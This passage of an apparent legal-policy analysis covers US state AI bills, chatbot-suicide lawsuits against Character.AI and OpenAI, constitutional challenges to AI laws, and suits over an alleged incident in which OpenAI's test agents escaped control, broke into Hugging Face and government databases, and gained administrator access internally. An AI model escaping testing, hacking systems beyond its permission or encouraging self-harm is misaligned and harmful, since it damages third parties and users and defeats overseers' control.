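The sponsors in Republican states had a legal reason to choose child safety. Storer told the Nebraska committee that LB 1083 complied with Trump's executive order because the order let states regulate AI where minors were concerned, and Doris made a similar argument in Tennessee. A chapter on discrimination would have invited conflict with the order, which had singled out Colorado's discrimination law for criticism. The sponsors' argument overstated the exemption's scope and did not save HB 286, but it gave Republican legislators a response to the White House.

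Allies also mattered. The Nebraska Family Alliance and the Catholic Conference supported a bill about chatbots and children, but neither is an obvious supporter of a law on biased hiring software. Connecticut, where Democrats control the legislature and the governorship, could include employment decisions in its law, although the law mainly requires disclosure and confirms that existing anti-discrimination rules apply to automated systems.

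There is also a practical reason. Safety plans and incident reports suit a company that runs a chatbot, but a frontier developer's safety plan would be an odd place to address bias in hiring tools, which comes mostly from the vendor and the employer.

Sponsors emphasized child safety, the more popular issue, which exposed them to a charge of bad faith. Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile opinion piece, accuses left-wing activists of using children to "smuggle" AI regulation into red states. That word is unfair to bills that stated their purpose openly, as the Illinois and Tennessee bills did by naming both public safety and child protection in their titles. But the case made for the bills did rely heavily on child safety. Fiefia told a story on the House floor about a teenager and a chatbot, and Doris told Tennessee's council that the bill focused on child safety and transparency,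 although its highest penalties were for frontier developers. A legislator persuaded by such stories can vote for a chatbot bill without addressing catastrophic risks, which is roughly what Utah's leaders did.

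## How lawsuits over individual harm bear on catastrophic risk

Parents whose child has died after months of conversation with a chatbot can sue its maker without waiting for new laws, even in a state whose politicians do not want to regulate AI. A court can make the company hand over its files and pay damages if it was careless. People who worry about catastrophe have reason to welcome these suits, because the files may show how the company tests and releases all its models. But courts award damages to people who have already been injured, and most of the harms people fear from advanced AI have not happened. In the autumn of 2026 several plaintiffs, including the state of California, looked for ways around this limit.

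### Why a death has a plaintiff

Most chatbot suits include a claim of negligence, for which the plaintiff must prove four things:

1. Duty: the company owed the victim reasonable care.
2. Breach: it fell short, for example by never testing how its chatbot talks to suicidal users.
3. Causation: the victim would not have died without that failure, and the company could have foreseen a death of that kind.
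4. Injury: the victim or the family suffered a real loss.

Under strict product liability, plaintiffs must prove that a product's design or warnings were defective instead of proving that the company was careless, so even a careful company can lose. California makes it easier still for plaintiffs to win. Once they show that a design caused the injury, the company, which holds the test results, can be made to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

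The idea of reasonable care can cover catastrophes. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Suppose that skipping a $2 million test leaves a 1% chance that a fault kills 100 people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is $10 million, which is more than the test costs, so skipping it is careless. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing 100,000 people gives the same expected loss, so skipping the test would be careless in that case too.

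Lawsuits over catastrophic risk have trouble showing injury and causation. Before a court considers the merits, a plaintiff needs standing, the right to bring the case. In federal court this means an injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is by a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state because of its general dangers. Such a plaintiff has to show an injury beyond the worry anyone could claim. If somebody used a model to make a pathogen, many people would be injured, but the developer would argue that the criminal caused the deaths.

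### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. That October, Garcia sued the service's operator, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

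In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to accept the defence that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She reasoned that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. That reasoning does not depend on the victim being a child, and a developer that releases a model able to help with cyberattacks also creates a foreseeable risk. But a trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts, and the judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed the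 ruling.

The first suit of this kind against OpenAI came in August 2025, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. One is for wrongful death, and another is for what Adam himself suffered. The seventh is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state later used in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

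The parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, while ChatGPT brought the subject up 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes a predictable decline that the company's systems "tracked but never stopped". California similarly alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the agents' escape for weeks. If both allegations are true, OpenAI had warning signs in each case and did not act on them.

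OpenAI's defence concentrates on causation. In November 2025 it answered that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. Suicide usually has several causes, so a jury will find it hard to decide whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, even if the Raines prove everything they say about its design.

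Many other families have sued since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California with its partners and added four in October 2026. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The courts have consolidated many of the earlier cases into one proceeding, so a single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many families at once.

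### A verdict on design

The plaintiffs in these cases can point to a verdict from 25 March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling and automatic play rather than other users' posts, because claims over the posts would have run into Section 230.

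The jury decided whether the companies had been careless in designing their platforms and warning users about them, because the judge had already thrown out the strict product-liability claims. So the verdict is only loosely a "design-defect precedent," as people call it, and it binds no other court. It mattered more because it showed companies and their lawyers what a jury might do. Meta reached a large settlement with state attorneys general in August, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest that it only made the states more eager to bring the October suits against OpenAI.

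The verdict's reasoning applies quite well to chatbots, because the company designs how its chatbot talks, but less well to bioweapons. The plaintiff had used the product for years and could describe to the jury what it did to her, while the victims of a bioweapon would never have used the model that helped make it.

### What the cases can do for catastrophic risk

For people worried about catastrophe, the most direct benefit of these lawsuits is discovery, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of a Google announcement. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the hurried tests were the ones meant to catch catastrophic risks. A lawsuit over a suicide could therefore produce sworn testimony about who decided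 to cut those tests short.

Discovery covers only what is relevant to the claim, so a plaintiff in a chatbot case has little right to files about bioweapons. Companies usually obtain orders keeping the documents confidential until trial. Discovery also burdens plaintiffs, as when OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who had attended Adam's memorial service.

Lawsuits can also create something close to a duty to test. A company's safety promises help show what reasonable care would have been, so a plaintiff can ask why the company did less than it promised. California already uses this argument over the break-in, citing OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. It alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the framework describes, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

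A company that expects a court to quote its promises may make vaguer ones and become less frank about danger. The law on warnings encourages disclosure, however, because a company that knew of a risk and kept quiet is in a worse position than one that disclosed it.

Insurance should extend the effect of these cases beyond the companies that lose them. An insurer that has to pay for chatbot deaths will want to know how a company tests its models, and will charge more if the testing is poor. But insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from corporate policies. Insurers can spread the cost of one large loss, but a single fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

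A disaster would also cost far more than any company could pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion a year, a twentieth of the expected damage. Its shareholders therefore have much less reason to pay for precautions than the expected damage would justify.

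Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that when a small accident reveals that a company was running a risk of a much larger one, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, while it still can. The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of near miss he had in mind. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation, and that juries may not use them to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. If Hugging Face proved losses of $1 million, it could expect at most about $9 million in punitive damages, whatever the break-in revealed about the risk to everyone else.

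### What they leave alone

Garcia's case ended in a settlement, as these suits most often do. A settlement compensates the family, but the documents usually stay confidential and nobody learns whether the product was defective. A plaintiff who refused to settle would do more for the public, but it is unreasonable to expect that of grieving parents.

Companies also tend to aim their fixes at people like the earlier victims. Character.AI stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the Raines sued. Neither would have helped Zane Shamblin, an adult student who killed himself in 2025. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, summarises his parents' claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people and, in a final four-hour conversation, romanticised suicide. However, OpenAI also retrained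 its model, with advice from mental-health specialists, to respond better to distressed users of any age.

None of these changes gives developers guidance on a model that can find unknown software vulnerabilities. A court decides whether one product hurt one person and cannot set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, though its ruling might partly address such a capability if it caused the victim's injury. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The state cites Adam Raine's death and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. If a court held OpenAI responsible for what a user did to other people, victims of an AI-aided attack could use the same reasoning,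 so the shooting would be a more useful test for catastrophic risk than the suicides.

### Suits that join the two

By the autumn some plaintiffs had begun to use one case to address both individual harm and catastrophic risk. Florida's original suit against OpenAI concerned children and a shooting, and its ten counts included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

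OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. California's complaint dates the pause from 25 September to 1 October, Headwaters Wire reports. The pause was short, and OpenAI had been under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in since July, but none of the combined bills in the state legislatures led to even a brief pause. Florida may find its motion hard to win, since courts usually fit an order to the injury proved, and outside oversight of unreleased models goes well beyond protecting children who use ChatGPT.

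The eight states that sued OpenAI in October combined individual harm and catastrophic risk from the start. Their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' evidence includes encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and the collection of children's data. It also includes "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, for which the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents.

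Deception is a good legal theory for combining individual harms with catastrophic risks. The states have to show that OpenAI called its products trustworthy when it knew otherwise. A suicide and a break-in are both evidence that the products weren't trustworthy, and the states don't have to show that they share a cause. But a company can remedy deception by making more modest claims, without making its models any safer.

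The politics of the suits are also unusual, because seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although Republican legislatures had passed no combined bill that year. One of the seven is Nebraska's, whose office had supported LB 1083 before a committee removed the half on catastrophic risk. An attorney general can sue without a committee's approval, and the suits rely on general consumer law, which the White House's March framework proposed to leave alone. A federal override of state AI laws might therefore not block the suits. Claims like Florida's over the shooting would be an exception, because the White House wanted to stop states from penalising developers for what a third party does with their models.

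### Suits about the break-in

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-crime law over the July break-in, before Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had done so. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the suit seeks a court order against further hacking. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". LASST may struggle to show that it is the right plaintiff, since the law gives the right to bring a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer.

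LASST also relies on a newer California law that could matter in both kinds of case, because it makes no distinction between a chatbot that coaches a teenager and an agent that breaks into a server. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system has been unable to argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A company can dispute causation and foreseeability in other ways, so OpenAI could still make most of its arguments about Adam Raine.

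On 12 November four non-profits went much further and asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They include Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online. The letter against the 2025 moratorium, from a coalition with AI-safety members, had led with children, whereas these consumer and online-safety groups led with catastrophe. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

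They make that claim to establish standing. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time to counter an unlawful practice. A year later the US Supreme Court took a much stricter view of standing in federal courts, which gives campaigners a strong reason to keep their cases in California's courts.

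The plaintiffs' case is harder on the merits. They allege five unlawful practices, including building systems that improve themselves, pursuing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape control. No statute forbids the pursuit of superintelligence, so they argue that it endangers public health and is a public nuisance. A judge would probably find it much easier to order a company to secure its test environment than to freeze an industry. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit accusing several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, so developers that slow down together may be sued for that too.

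### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI four days after the non-profits did. Unlike Garcia and the Raines, he doesn't need a victim, because the Unfair Competition Law lets him sue over unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices without showing that anyone lost money. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms or obstructs a whole community, and courts can order a company to remove one before it does more damage. On that theory, California's courts made lead paint manufacturers pay to deal with paint in old houses so that it would not poison more children. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law to opioid sales, so the theory remains contested.

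California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* covers much more than the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, also reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. According to Bonta, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its agents also broke into foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

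Harm to users plays only a small part in Bonta's argument. He says that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public and users of its services", but the users in his introduction are people who believed its assurances about security. He mentions neither children nor suicide there. He does connect present danger to future danger. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames the way OpenAI tested its models, and a few paragraphs later he quotes current and former employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He treats catastrophe as a reason for urgency, but the legal wrong he alleges is ordinary carelessness and deception, which is much easier to prove than a claim that depends on a forecast.

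If the court counts only the 80 losses of control, the penalties come to just $400,000, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each misleading statement to a customer counts as a violation, the total could be vastly larger, as it was when California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. So the deception of users, although a minor part of Bonta's account, may account for most of the financial threat. According to Boone, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the risky practices and change how it works. Such an order would do more for safety than penalties of either size.

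OpenAI told Boone that since the break-in it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. It promised to keep working with Bonta's office on standards for the whole industry. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is a poor sign for anyone relying on lawsuits for disclosure, because a state attorney general has more power to demand documents than a bereaved family does. Park reports in Forkast that fifteen Republican attorneys general from other states have formally told OpenAI to preserve its records of the July incident.

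Bonta names two general laws at the top of the complaint, one on business practices and one on nuisance, so a state can at least bring a case over a loss of control without a statute written for AI. The table compares his suit with the others.

| Suit | Harm to individuals | Wider danger | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia, October 2024 | Death of a 14-year-old | None | Product liability, negligence |
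| Raine, August 2025 | Death of a 16-year-old | None, though rushed testing is an issue | Product liability, negligence |
| Florida, June 2026 | Harm to children, a mass shooting | Oversight of new models, added in September | Negligence, nuisance, deception |
| LASST, September 2026 | None | Hugging Face break-in | Computer-crime law |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Harm to children, bad advice, data collection | "Rogue" agents | Deception |
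| Four non-profits, November 2026 | None | Cyberattacks, loss of control, superintelligence | Unfair competition, nuisance |
| California, November 2026 | Users misled about security | Agents out of control | Unfair competition, nuisance |

### Extinction as evidence

Plaintiffs in these cases may want to cite AI executives' warnings about catastrophe. The non-profits quote Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is a roughly 25% chance things go "really, really badly". Judges can exclude relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. In a trial over a suicide, a judge would have good reason to exclude Altman's remark, because it would be almost no help in deciding whether ChatGPT's design was defective and might make jurors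 want to punish him for something else. A plaintiff could still offer it as proof that the company knew its products were dangerous, but a warning about extinction is weak proof that the company knew about the risk of self-harm among teenagers.

The same remark is central to the non-profits' case, because they have to show that the defendants foresaw the danger. Prejudice is also less of a concern, because a judge will normally hear the case alone. California's supreme court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in cases under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state seeks penalties. The legal route that best suits catastrophic risk is therefore also the one where talk of catastrophe is least likely to cause a mistrial or an appeal. In a jury trial that covered both a child's death and loss of control, the defence could use each issue as grounds to object to the other.

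### A federal liability rule

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would write much of the chatbot plaintiffs' legal theory into federal law. It would define AI systems as products, settling a question that Judge Conway answered for only one app. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, and releasing an unreasonably dangerous system. A company that deploys someone else's system would be treated as its developer if it substantially changed or deliberately misused it. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could all sue, and states could keep stronger rules.

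The bill applies to both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that helps someone build a weapon, without naming either. This gives it an advantage over the combined state bills, because a committee that wanted only the child-safety provisions would have no separate catastrophic-risk section to remove. A general rule also avoids the problem ITIF raised about packages, because a senator has one question to decide.

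The Durbin-Hawley bill would still do much more to address everyday harms than catastrophic ones. People could sue only after a system had hurt someone, and the damages from a disaster could exceed what the developer was able to pay. Companies are also likely to resist the bill more than they would a disclosure rule, as they did with California's bills that exposed them to larger claims. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin leaves the Senate then, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it.

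## How rules about speech and discrimination expose a combined law

Companies and trade groups can also sue, and those that dislike an AI law will often ask a federal judge to block it before it takes effect. They usually argue that it violates the First Amendment, which protects the speech of both companies and people from government control. A law that combines everyday harms with catastrophic risks gives them more to challenge, because the rules on everyday harms often restrict speech, such as what a chatbot may tell a child or what a fake video may show a candidate doing. People who care mainly about the catastrophic-risk rules need to know whether a judge who blocks the speech rules will block those too.

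### From a rule to an injunction

The judge first asks whether the rule affects speech. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft does not, but a ban on certain answers does. So does an order to publish something, because the First Amendment also covers forced speech. The judge then asks whether the rule depends on the content of the speech, which largely decides which test the state must pass.

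| Test | When judges use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on the content of speech, or forces a company to say something that isn't commercial | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule affects speech regardless of content, or limits most kinds of commercial speech | An important interest, and a reasonably close fit |
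| *Zauderer* test | The rule forces a company to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden on speech |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny. The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, is much easier to pass, so states defending disclosure laws try hard to persuade courts to apply it. A law can also fail for vagueness if it doesn't tell people clearly what it forbids, and judges are stricter about this when speech is at stake.

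A company can ask a court to block a law for its own business or to strike it down for everyone. The Supreme Court made the second route harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The challenger must identify everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. If a rule covers 100 kinds of situations and violates free speech in 20 of them, a company in one of the 20 can win for itself, but the rule stays in force for everyone else.

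In most of these cases, the main question is whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. The company has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour an order. In free-speech cases, judges who think the company will probably win usually infer the rest. One exception came in September 2026, when a judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, the judge found that the balance weighed heavily in the state's favour. The judge also counted xAI's delay in suing against it, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises as a threat to free speech generally.

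Finally, the judge has to decide whether to block one provision or the whole law, a question of severability that state law governs. California's courts ask whether the text still makes sense without the invalid part, whether the rest can work by itself, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest if it had known that the invalid part would fail.

### Reports, deepfakes and children's feeds

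A law that only requires disclosure is not guaranteed the easier test. California's AB 587 made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how often they acted against each. It did not require any company to have a policy on them. The trial judge applied the easier test, from *Zauderer*, and let the law stand.

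On 4 September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The judges reasoned that a company's terms of service may be commercial speech, but that its views on what counts as hate speech or misinformation are political opinions. They therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the reports could pass. The appeals judges left the trial judge to decide whether the rest of the law could stand. In February 2025 the two sides agreed to a permanent ban on enforcing key parts of AB 587, and according to AEI, the less problematic parts remain in force.

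California's laws on election deepfakes did worse in court. On 5 August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655, which put duties on large online platforms, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites. He did not need to rule on free speech. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports his conclusion that no part of the law could be severed and kept, because federal law overrode all of it.

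He did rule on it later that month, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. AB 2839 banned realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found the law restricted far more speech than necessary. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. It allowed satire only with a label so large that it could fill the screen, which he said "would kill the joke". He also found the law vague, since the same video might hurt a candidate with some voters and help with others.

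Mendez struck down all of AB 2839 even though it had a severability clause. California suggested deleting the size requirement for labels, but he answered that the law would then require labels from satirists but not on more harmful fakes that weren't humorous. His order protects only the people and the publication that sued. A similar order against a frontier law would matter more, because such laws regulate so few companies that exempting one could remove much of their effect.

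The fight over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code shows how a flaw in one provision can hold up others. The legislature passed the code unanimously in 2022 to protect children's privacy and well-being online. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before it took effect, and a judge blocked all of it in 2023. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2024. It kept the block on a requirement that companies assess risks to children in written reports and reduce those risks, and on provisions whose wording depended on that requirement. One of those provisions gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before the state could seek penalties.

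The trial judge then blocked the whole code again, partly because the legislature had passed it only after adding the 90-day period. The Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order on 12 March 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). It reasoned that legislators had changed several other provisions at the same time, so the sequence did not prove that the 90-day period had won the votes. The judges also lifted the block on age estimation, largely because NetChoice had not shown how the rule would work across all the businesses it covered. California pointed out that NetChoice had not challenged about half of the code's privacy and data protections, though both orders had blocked them.

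The appeals court kept the block on rules that bar companies from using children's data or manipulative design in ways "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. The judges thought the phrase could cover anything from financial exploitation to hurt feelings, and that a company with millions of young users might break the law if one of them reacted badly. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the code might stay unenforceable for some time, since California had previously agreed to a pause when NetChoice renewed its challenge. By then the law, which no legislator had opposed, had been in litigation for more than three years.

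The same three appeals judges decided *X Corp.* and both appeals over the code, and Mendez decided both deepfake cases. These rulings are therefore a good guide to how a California law will fare, but other courts may be more lenient. In June 2026, for example, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio upheld the state's social media law for minors. Masnick and Gellis attribute that decision to moral panic in *netchoice*.

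### Colorado's discrimination law

Rules against biased software raise further constitutional questions, and Colorado was the first state to test them with a broad law. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the law mainly required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI to manage its risks, assess its impact and take active steps to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and education. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* reports that each violation could cost up to $20,000 and that only the attorney general could enforce the law.

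Colorado's AI law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to defend it, called it "really problematic". xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, quoted him in the complaint it filed on 9 April (xAI 2026). The company argued that building an AI model is an "expressive act". It said a duty to prevent discrimination forces developers to change their training data and instructions to fit the state's views on fairness and race, and so must pass strict scrutiny (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). xAI also argued that key terms, such as "historical discrimination", were too vague.

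The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. It argued that the law's provisions favouring diversity violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by treating people differently because of characteristics such as race. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's AI rules. A rule on weapons risk doesn't sort people by race or sex, so this argument threatens only the discrimination provisions of a combined law.

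On 27 April the court suspended the case and barred Colorado from starting investigations under the act until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Weiser and xAI had asked for the pause together, according to Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). No judge had ruled on whether the law was constitutional, although some accounts say that the court blocked it. The legislature then replaced the law, by votes of 57–6 and 34–1 according to the legal news site LawFuel, and Polis signed the new version, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

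The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). It requires companies to keep records, tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and respect certain rights of those people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The court's order allows xAI to challenge any replacement law once Colorado has written the detailed rules, although EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the rewrite may leave xAI with little or nothing to contest. The Federal Trade Commission criticised even this weaker law in a proposed policy statement that summer, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

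The lawsuit was one of several reasons for the retreat. Businesses disliked the original act, Polis had doubts about it from the start, and his working group had proposed changes three weeks before xAI sued. But no one had introduced a bill to change the act when xAI sued, and a new law was in place five weeks later. The new law dropped the discrimination duty without any court finding it unconstitutional, so its opponents needed only a credible threat and a state that was reluctant to defend it.

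The pause stopped Colorado from investigating any violation of the act. If the act had included a chapter on catastrophic risk, the state could not have investigated a company for lacking a weapons-risk plan either, unless the parties had agreed to exempt that chapter. Legislators would then have reopened the whole text under pressure from a company that the chapter regulated.

### A duty to publish plans for catastrophe

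None of these rulings concerns a duty to publish a catastrophic-risk plan, like those in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The best guide is xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. xAI argued that the law forced it to speak and to give away trade secrets.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training-data transparency law, criticizing "generalizations and hypotheticals" in xAI's case (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), so a better-prepared company might do better. xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's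 *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief in which free-speech lawyers support California, arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about products. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the case important even though the law is modest, because the case previews constitutional arguments that could return.

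A company challenging a risk-plan duty would probably cite *X Corp.* and argue that the state was making it take sides on whether AI is dangerous. The argument has some force because, although a developer's testing methods are facts about a product, deciding when a model becomes too dangerous is a judgement, and some people regard the whole subject as science fiction. The 2024 ruling on the design code would also help the company, because the duty in that case likewise required businesses to assess and reduce risks. Because a frontier law treats a handful of similar companies alike, a challenger could more easily show that the same problem arises every time the law applies, as X did with AB 587.

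The state would have good answers. The reports in *X Corp.* were about other people's political speech, and the assessments in the design code required companies to judge whether online material might harm children. A weapons-risk plan is about whether the company's own product could help kill people, which is closer to a safety warning, and the appeals court has treated warnings on retail products as commercial speech. Trade secrets are also less of a problem for California's SB 53 because developers can black them out. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass death is about as compelling an interest as a state can have, although a judge might ask why the company must publish the plan instead of sending it to the state in confidence.

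A plan for catastrophic risk seems likely to survive a legal challenge, especially the parts about testing, security and incident reports. Its legal position might get worse if the subject became partisan, because the easier test requires the information to be uncontroversial. Judges have not settled how controversial a subject must be before a factual statement about it counts as controversial.

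### A combined bill in court

Suppose California passed a bill with four parts:

1. **Children.** Chatbot companies publish a plan to prevent harm to "a child's well-being", and their chatbots remind minors every hour that they are talking to a machine.
2. **Misinformation.** The same companies report how they define political misinformation and stop their chatbots from producing it.
3. **Weapons.** Frontier developers publish how they test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, protect the weights from theft, and report serious incidents to the attorney general.
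4. **Enforcement.** A company that has filed all the required documents has 60 days to fix any violation before the state can sue.

A trade group sues a month before the law takes effect. The table shows how a judge who followed the rulings above might treat each duty.

| Duty | Main objection | Closest ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report definitions of misinformation | Forces political opinions | *X Corp.* | Blocked |
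| Stop chatbots producing misinformation | Depends on content, vague | *Kohls* | Blocked |
| Plan for children's well-being | Vague, requires judging content | Design code, 2024 and 2026 | Probably blocked as worded |
| Hourly reminder | Forced speech, but factual | *Zauderer* | Probably survives |
| Publish weapons tests | Forced speech about danger | AB 2013 | Probably survives |
| Secure the weights, report incidents | Little or no speech involved | None needed | Survives |
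| 60 days to fix violations | Depends on the blocked documents | Design code, 2024 | Falls, or needs rewriting |

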